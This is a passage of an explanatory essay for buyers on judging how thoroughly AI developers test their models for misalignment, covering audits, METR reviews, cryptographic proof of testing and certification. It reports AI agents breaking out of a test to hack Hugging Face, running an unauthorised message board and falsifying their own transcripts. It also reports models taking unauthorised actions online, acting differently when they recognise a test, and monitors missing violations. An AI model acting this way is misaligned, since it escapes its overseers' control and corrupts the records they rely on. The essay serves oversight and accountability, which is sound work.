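Suppose a developer has five versions of a test, each with an independent 50 percent chance of catching a misaligned model. If it reports all five results, at least one will reveal the misalignment 97 percent of the time. If it reports only the cleanest result, the misaligned model will look clean 97 percent of the time. If 10 percent of models are misaligned, five clean results leave a 0.3 percent chance of misalignment, while one clean result picked from five leaves a 9.7 percent chance. The developer did the same work and reported its results truthfully in both cases.

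Developers can also choose favourable comparisons. Mowshowitz found that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always scored better. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. If three models are ranked at random on each measure, the new one will beat a given predecessor half the time, but will beat at least one of the two predecessors two thirds of the time. Argon may well be better than both, but a buyer needs all the scores to check.

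Developers sometimes leave out the sample size. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as a monitor and missed 19 percent of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. When it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, it missed 51 percent. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system card omits the number of records and the reason the monitor got worse. If both figures come from the same records, there could have been as few as 37. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 19 percent figure would then run from 8 to 35 percent, compared with about 18 to 20 percent for 3,700 records.

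A buyer should also ask how hard the testers tried to draw out bad behaviour. OpenAI wrote in the o1 system card that its tests of dangerous capabilities gave only a lower bound on the risk, since different prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. Mowshowitz replied that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. A list of the methods testers tried, including those that found nothing, would help a buyer judge how far apart the two bounds might be.

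### What would have stopped the release?

If no result could have stopped a release, the developer had little reason to search carefully. The o1 card did contain a clear rule. OpenAI rated dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and could release only models rated medium or below once safeguards were in place. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for help with biological and similar weapons. Underestimating either by one level would have let through a model that the rule should have stopped, so it was more important to test the right version. Mowshowitz thought o1 was probably not that dangerous, but that the same mistakes could let a later model through.

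Other statements are less useful. In Argon's model card, Google reported that its red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Without knowing the thresholds, a buyer cannot tell whether Argon passed easily or whether any plausible model would have passed.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic reworded some of its thresholds in its August risk report, and Mowshowitz found that the one for new biological weapons had narrowed to cover only whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He argues that developers should need strong reasons to loosen a rule while a release is pending. A buyer can compare the wording before and after a release, and ask the developer for an example of a test result that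 delayed a launch.

### Who could keep a finding quiet?

A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that the company's safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether the company had done it. Staff in that position would struggle to notice a missing result, let alone complain about one. A buyer should ask who can delay or edit a system card, and whether anybody outside the product team can publish an objection. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of each risk report. It had not requested one for the August report, although METR reviewed part of it.

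Outside testers can publish findings that a developer would rather keep private, but the developer usually decides whether they get access to the model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, similar American organisations did get access, and the institute had never missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. In August the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. A suspicious buyer might conclude that Anthropic was avoiding a tester that had embarrassed it.

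Anthropic did not say why it had left out the institute. Speaking about access generally, it said that only vetted organisations could use the model and that all of them were American for now. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı* reports that the company wanted to widen access but gave no timetable. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* adds that Anthropic declined to comment on the exclusion, but had said a week earlier that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. In June, the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using two earlier Anthropic models. Some British officials suspected that it had also asked Anthropic to leave out the institute, though nobody had confirmed this. Later in September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered a second such refusal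 by Anthropic and a reported White House request that American testing come first.

The refusal is evidence about Anthropic's diligence only if the company had a choice. Suppose a buyer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careless developers would refuse such a tester 60 percent of the time and careful ones 20 percent. A refusal then raises the chance of carelessness from 50 to 75 percent. If there was an 80 percent chance that the government would force either kind of developer to refuse, the figure rises only to 52 percent. Whatever the reason for the refusal, buyers have one less source of evidence. This includes buyers of Claude Fable 5.1, a more widely sold version of the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

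According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR one day after the Financial Times reported the refusal. The timing makes the agreement weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves without public scrutiny, but METR's work could still be useful.

Access can also come with restrictions. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release, but Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's own models to process Astra's full reasoning, and that the institute said this made its tests less effective and harder to compare. Testers' results may also be left out of the system card. The American and British institutes both tested o1 before its release, and OpenAI's card mentioned the tests but didn't include the results. Buyers could read them because the American institute published its own summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's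 o1 Model*.

### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with redactions where necessary. Delaney and colleagues compared the rules in April 2026 and describe the two texts as substantially identical. The framework must cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. Developers must also report on these internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

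Developers have to follow the framework they publish, but neither law sets a minimum standard for what it promises. A developer could promise its testers three days with each model and comply by giving them three days. The laws penalize developers for breaking specific promises but don't require them to make any. This may discourage such promises, since a failure to do "appropriate testing" is harder to prove than a failure to provide 30 days of testing. A buyer should look in the framework for commitments that an outsider could show to be broken, such as a number of days, a list of tests or a result that would stop a release.

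The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. It binds only developers that sign it, but others must still show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess whether a model could automate AI research, and protect against models that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models. This last duty matters for diligence because a developer that relies on one model to test another may miss flaws that the two share.

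Buyers do not see these descriptions, just as they do not see incident reports. But once a developer has written one, it could share the parts about testing with little extra work. It may refuse because of trade secrets or security, so a buyer can offer to read those parts in confidence. If the developer still refuses, the buyer has more reason to suspect that the testing was thin.

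## Checking the developer's account from outside

A developer still writes the private documents it lets a buyer read. To check them, someone outside the company has to compare them with the raw test records, what the staff say, or the model itself. The table lists the main kinds of check, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | A false claim it could expose | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
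| Questions to the developer | "We tested extensively", from a developer that can give no figures | A confident lie |
| Unredacted documents | A public summary that is more reassuring than the internal one | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | "We follow this procedure before every release" | Problems that the staff don't know about |
| Raw transcripts | "The model stayed within its bounds in every test" | Tests that the developer left out or never ran |
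| Rerunning a random sample of tests | Results that the developer invented, or got from a different model | A weak test, which comes out clean again |
| Independent tests on the same model | "The model doesn't do this", from a developer that never tried to make it | Behaviour that the outsiders don't think of either |
| Work inside the company | "We review every alert", when some systems send no alerts | Whatever the outsiders have no time to examine |

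### Questions, documents and interviews

For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR sent the company a checklist of the assumptions its own conclusions would depend on. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says the reviewers then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, whether training could have made the model's written reasoning less revealing, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. The reviewers had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith, and they acknowledged that their methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

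With unredacted documents, an outsider can compare a developer's public statements with its internal ones. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence wasn't a lie, but only someone who had seen both versions could tell how close the estimate was to 2.

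Interviews help outsiders interpret what they have read. In its largest assessment of Anthropic, METR revised its understanding of what might slow the company's progress several times as it received more detailed information. A reviewer that stopped after the first batch of documents might have published a mistake. The roughly 15 interviews in that assessment still did not cover particularly sensitive topics.

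### What the transcripts showed at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reported that the agents did so to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and came to a different view after reading the transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board the agents had set up.

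About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers seemed mainly to want to know how the test's scoring program worked. They had already found a way to calculate the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method. Securing the answers better would therefore not have removed their reason for the attack.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another at least once. All the falsification they saw was small in scale. Still, anyone who requests raw transcripts from a developer should ask whether the model could have altered them.

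The investigators also had far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. For a while they thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of the agents' project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually for one organising much of the work. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the investigators back after their first report raised questions about how it had put the data together, and again after their second noted gaps.

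OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as July 7 to 13. METR says the period began on June 26, although nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from July 7 or later. OpenAI excluded its own investigation, its planned remedies and earlier incidents in training. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents behaved, but not why OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier warnings, which matters more to a buyer judging OpenAI's diligence. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so their work is not an endorsement of it.

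A commenter on the *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such a search could show that a developer had missed the same problem many times before.

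Anthropic's break-ins have had less public scrutiny from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* treats METR's probe into the year's hacking incidents as separate from METR's November report on Anthropic. On December 5, 2026, METR's home page featured the OpenAI investigation but no equivalent for Anthropic. METR may not feature everything it publishes, but most of the detailed public information about the break-ins still comes from Anthropic, in documents such as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

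### Running the tests again

An outsider who reruns a developer's tests depends less on the developer's records. The developer first hands over a numbered list of all its tests and their results. The outsider then picks some at random and reruns them on the same model with the same settings. The list has to come first because a developer that knew which tests the outsider would pick could report only those accurately.

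An outsider has to compare failure rates instead of single results, because the same test can give different results when rerun. Suppose a developer reports that its model misbehaved in 1 percent of 3,000 tests. An outsider who reruns 200 of them should see about two failures. Six or more would happen by chance only about 1 time in 60. That result would give the outsider good reason to suspect that the developer missed failures, left them out of its report or tested a different version of the model. Running 200 tests costs about a fifteenth as much as running all 3,000.

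The outsider can also reread a random sample of the original transcripts. If the reruns match the reported rate but the outsider finds failures in transcripts the developer had marked as clean, the developer ran the tests as described and the problem is in its review of the transcripts.

A rerun can't show that a test was too easy or that the developer never tried an important situation. To find these gaps, outsiders need to run their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it caught Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions on the internet.

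### Five reviews of one developer

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much such reviews can differ. Three of the five reviews below concern misalignment, including sabotage, which here means harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own. The other two concern how far AI can automate research. Readers can learn little from these two about Anthropic's search for misalignment, but a good deal about how carefully it handles evidence.

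| Review | What METR worked from | Main criticism | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers, interviews | The tests could miss misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't write down | Low |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report and other private material | The alignment tests may not be sensitive enough | Very low but not negligible |
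| May 2026, automated research | Private material, some of it from an earlier review | The evidence doesn't support the conclusion | Very low |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Doubts about the method | Low |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | Low |

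METR agreed all five times that the risk of catastrophe was low, but in May it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. A buyer who read only METR's conclusions would think that Anthropic had made its case every time. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about what the model could do, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

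The March review is the most useful for judging how hard Anthropic looked. METR doubted the sensitivity of the tests for misalignment, partly because evaluation awareness might have weakened their results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and suspected that there was more. There was at least one serious case. In January, an early version of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, had broken into an outsider's system. METR could not have learned this from Anthropic's documents, because Anthropic did not find out until August. METR said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable, but public use could not have revealed the break-in, which had happened in a test.

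In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that the model might do a lot of simple, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not make this obvious. A draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes improved Anthropic's report but make it harder to see how careful Anthropic had been before anyone checked. For both the March and May reviews, METR published one version covering the document as it arrived and another covering the corrected document. METR recommended the first to readers, and a buyer judging Anthropic's diligence should read it too.

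The October 2026 review rested on much less, and Anthropic could redact any part of Jurkovic and colleagues' text or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Even an unused veto makes such a review weaker evidence, because if developers always vetoed harsh reviews, buyers would see only mild, unredacted ones.

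In November the terms were almost reversed. Over about 11 weeks METR saw scores for unreleased models, computing figures, staff surveys and internal forecasts, though Anthropic withheld information in a few cases as too sensitive. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's private report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say so. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's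 Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by July.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He may be right, but the review with the best access is then the hardest for outsiders to check, while the unredacted October review may have contained few secrets to remove. A buyer therefore can't tell which review to trust by counting redactions. It is better to ask what the reviewers saw and whether they could say that something important was missing.

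### How independent are the reviewers?

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The Decoder reports that METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

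None of the four companies could veto the report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier terms. But each company could have left the project without public mention at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company dropped out after a bad result. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, even though a buyer choosing between two developers wants them.

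METR openly says the reason is that it relies on good working relationships with the companies. One reader of the Frontier Risk Report commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. It does accept access to their models and free usage, which it estimates was worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation.

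In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify auditors with such ties, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

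By October Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." If each spent 2,000 hours a year reading transcripts, at 10 minutes per transcript, the six would read 72,000 a year. Anthropic's September search flagged 9.2 million. Six people can still learn a lot by reading random samples and by asking why a system that should produce alerts has produced none. Someone doing that might have noticed the gap in the bioweapons filters well before eleven months had passed.

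Gyges's "No" seems too strong given what METR has published. A reviewer that merely wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's evidence inadequate in May or suggested in November that the company had crossed a threshold. But METR's own account of its compromises suggests that buyers should give more weight to the criticisms it publishes than to the absence of other criticisms. A developer can also end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

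### Proving that a test ran

Cryptography and secure hardware can prove some facts about a search without a reviewer whom everyone trusts.

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer commit to a test plan in advance without revealing it. The developer adds some random characters to the file containing the plan, then puts the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. It publishes the hash before the tests begin. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the plan, and in practice nobody can write a different plan with the same hash. Without the random characters, someone could guess likely plans, hash them and look for a match. After the tests, the developer shows the file to a buyer, who hashes it. If the result matches the published hash, the plan existed before the tests and hasn't changed since.

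Committing to a test plan in advance makes it harder for a developer to run five versions of a test and report only the cleanest result. But the developer could still commit to five plans and reveal only one, so buyers need a public register that shows how many commitments each developer has made. Even with a register, buyers can't see tests that the developer ran without committing to them.

A developer can commit to its results in the same way. It hashes each of 3,000 transcripts, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes. A buyer then picks 50 transcripts at random. For each one, the developer supplies the transcript and about 12 hashes, from which the buyer can recalculate the published hash. The developer can't replace an embarrassing transcript once it knows which ones the buyer wants.

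A developer could falsify some of its test transcripts before it publishes the hash. If it falsified 5 percent of 3,000 transcripts, a random sample of 50 would include at least one fake 92 percent of the time, and the buyer would then have to recognise it. If it falsified only three, the sample would include one just 5 percent of the time. Serious misbehaviour is rare in tests, so a dishonest developer may need to hide only three transcripts. A system that hashes each transcript as soon as the test ends, and that the testing staff can't edit, would leave less opportunity to falsify them.

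Secure hardware can tie results to a particular model. Some processors, including recent AI chips from Nvidia, can certify what software they are running in a protected mode, using a secret key unique to the chip. This is called attestation. A developer could load a model and a test into such a machine, which would produce a signed statement containing hashes of the model, the test program and the results. The statement should also cover any standing instructions and filters. A buyer would check the signature using information from the chip's manufacturer. If the servers that later handle the buyer's requests attest to the same model hash, the buyer knows that the tested model is the one on sale, which readers of the o1 system card had no way to check.

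The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from some processors of this kind. A developer that runs its own data centre has the same physical access, so the proof is stronger when someone else runs the machines.

These methods show that a stated test ran on a stated model. They don't show that the test was any good, that the model failed to notice it was being tested, or that anyone competent read the transcripts. Buyers would learn very little from a null result on the weak test in the worked example, even if the developer committed to the test in advance, ran it on the right model in secure hardware and proved every step. The proof mainly helps the developer that ran the strong test, because a careless rival can no longer claim to have run it. Someone still has to read the test program and judge its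 strength, for example by trying it on models with planted flaws.

### What a buyer without access can do

A buyer that spends $100,000 a year on a model can't pay for a $2 million inspection, but 400 such buyers could for $5,000 each. European banking rules already allow banks that use the same cloud provider to audit it jointly. A group also has more bargaining power, because a developer can ignore one small customer more easily than 400. But each buyer would prefer the others to pay, since it will probably hear about any serious problem anyway. An insurer or trade association that already collects money from all of them could avoid this problem. The group should settle the reviewer's terms before the work starts, including who sets the scope and whether the developer can stop publication of the findings.

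Published reviews are free to read, and a buyer can use them to adjust a developer's claims. Suppose a developer says that its tests catch 80 percent of misaligned models, but a reviewer's concerns about evaluation awareness persuade the buyer that the true figure could be 40 percent. If 10 percent of models are misaligned, the lower catch rate raises the chance that a model with a clean result is misaligned from 2.2 to 6.3 percent. The buyer might then give the model less access to its systems than planned.

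Any customer can also ask to rerun 30 tests, picked at random from the developer's numbered list, on the model it has bought, using its ordinary account. If the developer reported no failures and the customer sees several, either the reported results are wrong or the model or its settings have changed. Thirty clean results are weak evidence of safety, since by the rule of three the failure rate could still be about 10 percent, but they make it less likely that the developer invented its figures.

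A developer may refuse to share its tests because they would lose their value if they leaked into training data. The buyer can suggest that a third party run them instead, or ask for tests the developer has already retired.

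## Choosing a certificate that covers the process

A buyer that can't inspect a developer's testing can ask for a certificate, in which a third party states what it has checked. The certifier might say that the model is safe, that the model passed a named test, or that the developer's search for misalignment met a specified standard.

Nobody can honestly call a model safe when neither the developer nor anyone else knows whether it is misaligned. In the worked example, 2.2 percent of the models that pass the strong test are misaligned. A certifier that called 1,000 of these models safe would be wrong about 22 of them and couldn't tell which. It could publish the 2.2 percent figure instead, but that figure assumes that 10 percent of models are misaligned to begin with, which the certifier can't check either.

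A certifier can know that a model passed a named test, because it can watch the test or rerun it. This may not be worth much, since a pass on the weak test in the worked example still leaves a 9.1 percent chance of misalignment. It can also know whether a search met a stated standard, because the search leaves records. A statement about how the testing was done is a process certificate, and a good one might read like this invented example:

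> From August 3 to August 28 we had access to version 4.2 of the model, a full list of the developer's tests, and every transcript. The developer ran 3,000 tests in 300 situations, and its staff read 600 of the transcripts. In a blind trial, they found 15 of 20 planted flaws. We do not know whether the model is misaligned.

A buyer can use the 15 out of 20 to estimate the detection probability. A certificate showing only that the developer followed its own procedure is much less useful, because that procedure might require just an afternoon of testing.

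### How much the auditor could see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | A conclusion it could support | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks with several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
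| AAL-2 | Months with one or more systems, sample logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own test results, and the company followed its release rules | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years of full access to every model, with authority to examine anything | The company hid no training run above an agreed size | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
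| AAL-4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several separately chosen audit teams | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tried to cheat | That nobody has compromised the hardware supply chain or invented a new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The assurance level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a buyer has to read both the level and the conclusion.

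AAL-2 is the lowest level at which a buyer learns much about diligence. An AAL-1 auditor can't detect a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and would be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's November review of Anthropic had several features of AAL-2, though it did not cover misalignment. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now. They thought AAL-3 would be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

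To rule out deception by the developer, an auditor would have to show that there are no hidden models. One method is to account for computing power. Suppose a company's 100,000 AI chips provide 9 million chip-days over 90 days, and its declared work used 8.5 million. The auditor would want to know what happened to the other 500,000, which could run 10,000 chips for 50 days. The auditor would also need logs that reveal tampering, proof from the chips about what they ran, and physical tests of some of the hardware. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted computing power. Some of the tools are at an early stage. For example, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

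Even an AAL-4 audit would rule out only deception by the developer. If a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, an honest developer could pass at every level without knowing that the model is misaligned. A buyer therefore still needs an estimate of the detection probability.

Auditors can also reach a correct conclusion about the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may have many versions of a model, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, and that an audit of the best-behaved version can mislead. One of the models in Anthropic's break-ins was an internal research model, so a certificate for the company's public products would not have covered it.

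### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 examine

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, an accredited body first reviews the documents and design of this management system, then checks whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* summarises a separate standard that sets requirements for the certifying bodies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that a developer has a procedure for testing its models and follows it, but not that the procedure would catch many problems.

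AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board, says that outside auditors check the applicant's controls, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. The standard calls for outside tests at least every three months, including tests of whether the agent uses its tools for unauthorised actions. These tests could reveal some kinds of misalignment.

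But many agents run on a model from another company. AIUC-1 requires the agent's maker to check how the model's developer handles data, security and legal compliance, but none of its requirements covers how hard the developer searched the model for misalignment. A bank that buys a certified agent therefore learns something about the agent but very little about the diligence of the model's developer.

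Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which agent to certify. The applicant also chooses its own auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC also helps applicants fix their gaps before the assessment. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents, a reason for care that most certifiers don't have. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), AIUC also helps fund AVERI, the institute Brundage founded, so the people designing AI audits are not entirely separate from those selling certificates.

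AIUC writes that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety, and buyers should go by that description rather than the sales page from BSI, one of the firms that audit for AIUC-1. BSI's page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, advertises that the certificate helps organisations demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real use.

### Why developers choose easy certificates

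Developers usually decide which certificate to seek. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, sellers who choose their test in private end up with a pass/fail test that is too easy to pass. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a quarter of tests give no result. Buyers expect every seller to take a test with a pass mark of 1/2. A product that passes is worth 0.75 on average. A product without a certificate is worth 0.35, because it may have failed or its test may have given no result. Sellers get 0.5 on average.

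One seller now secretly takes a test with a pass mark of 1/3. Buyers pay only 0.67 for a pass on this easier test, but the seller passes 50 percent of the time instead of 37.5 percent. When it has no pass to show, buyers still pay 0.35 because they don't know it took the easier test. The seller gets 0.508 on average, slightly more than the others, so they switch too. Once buyers realize this, the price of an uncertified product falls to 0.33. No seller can then gain by switching to a harder or an easier test.

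DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle: sellers end up choosing the test that makes an uncertified product worth the least.

Buyers would learn more from a higher standard. Knowing whether a product has a certificate explains 33 percent of the variation in quality with a pass mark of 1/3, and 45 percent with a pass mark of 1/2. Sellers get the same 0.5 on average either way. The standard can also be too high. A pass mark of 0.9 would explain only 20 percent, because so few products would pass.

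When tests cost money, a minimum standard also reduces the number of sellers who get tested. Competition between certifiers may not help, because in the model a monopoly certifier sets a higher pass mark than competing certifiers do. However, the monopoly's fees deter some sellers from testing.

For AI, the standard should apply to the developer's search for flaws. A regulator, or a group of hospitals that buy together, could refuse any certificate below AAL-2 or any developer that finds fewer than 15 of 20 planted flaws. The standard would also have to specify how hard the planted flaws are to find, or developers would look for a certifier that uses easy ones.

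### When certificates are unreliable

A certifier can also make mistakes. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, studied how such mistakes affect a market in an experiment with 152 students in Vietnam. In each round, two sellers received products of random quality and set their prices, and two buyers, who couldn't see the quality, decided whether to buy.

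In some sessions, sellers could pay for a certificate that showed the true quality. In others the certificate was noisy, showing the true quality with a probability of 50 to 90 percent and a random quality otherwise. A third group of sessions had no certificates. Sellers could hide a result they disliked and claim whatever they wanted instead. Without certificates, when quality ranged from 50 to 100, sellers claimed an average of 88, although the true average was 75.

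The table gives average profits per round.

| Certificates | Buyers, quality 50 to 100 | Sellers, quality 50 to 100 | Buyers, quality 80 to 100 | Sellers, quality 80 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 48.8 | 39.3 | 49.2 |
| Accurate | 16.8 | 42.6 | 36.2 | 45.8 |
| Noisy | 4.5 | 44.8 | 15.3 | 64.1 |

Buyers did worse with noisy certificates than with none. When products were similar, sellers did best with noisy certificates. Shapiro and Vu explain that two equally good products can get different results by luck, so buyers see a difference that doesn't exist and sellers compete less on price. Developers with similar models may therefore have little reason to demand more accurate certificates. However, the evidence for this is limited because the sessions with similar products had only 12 to 20 participants each.

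When quality ranged from 50 to 100, buyers in the experiment were also less likely to buy if sellers could have shown a certificate but didn't. They bought 79 percent of the time when no certificates existed. When accurate certificates were available but neither seller showed one, they bought 69 percent of the time, even though average prices in that market were lower. With noisy certificates, this fell to 63 percent. When quality ranged from 80 to 100, buyers bought more than 90 percent of the time whatever the sellers disclosed, probably because even the worst product was good.

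The sellers in the experiment knew their own quality, but an AI developer without a process certificate may never have applied for one. A buyer can ask the developer whether it has ever applied for a certificate and not received it.

### Making certifiers do the work

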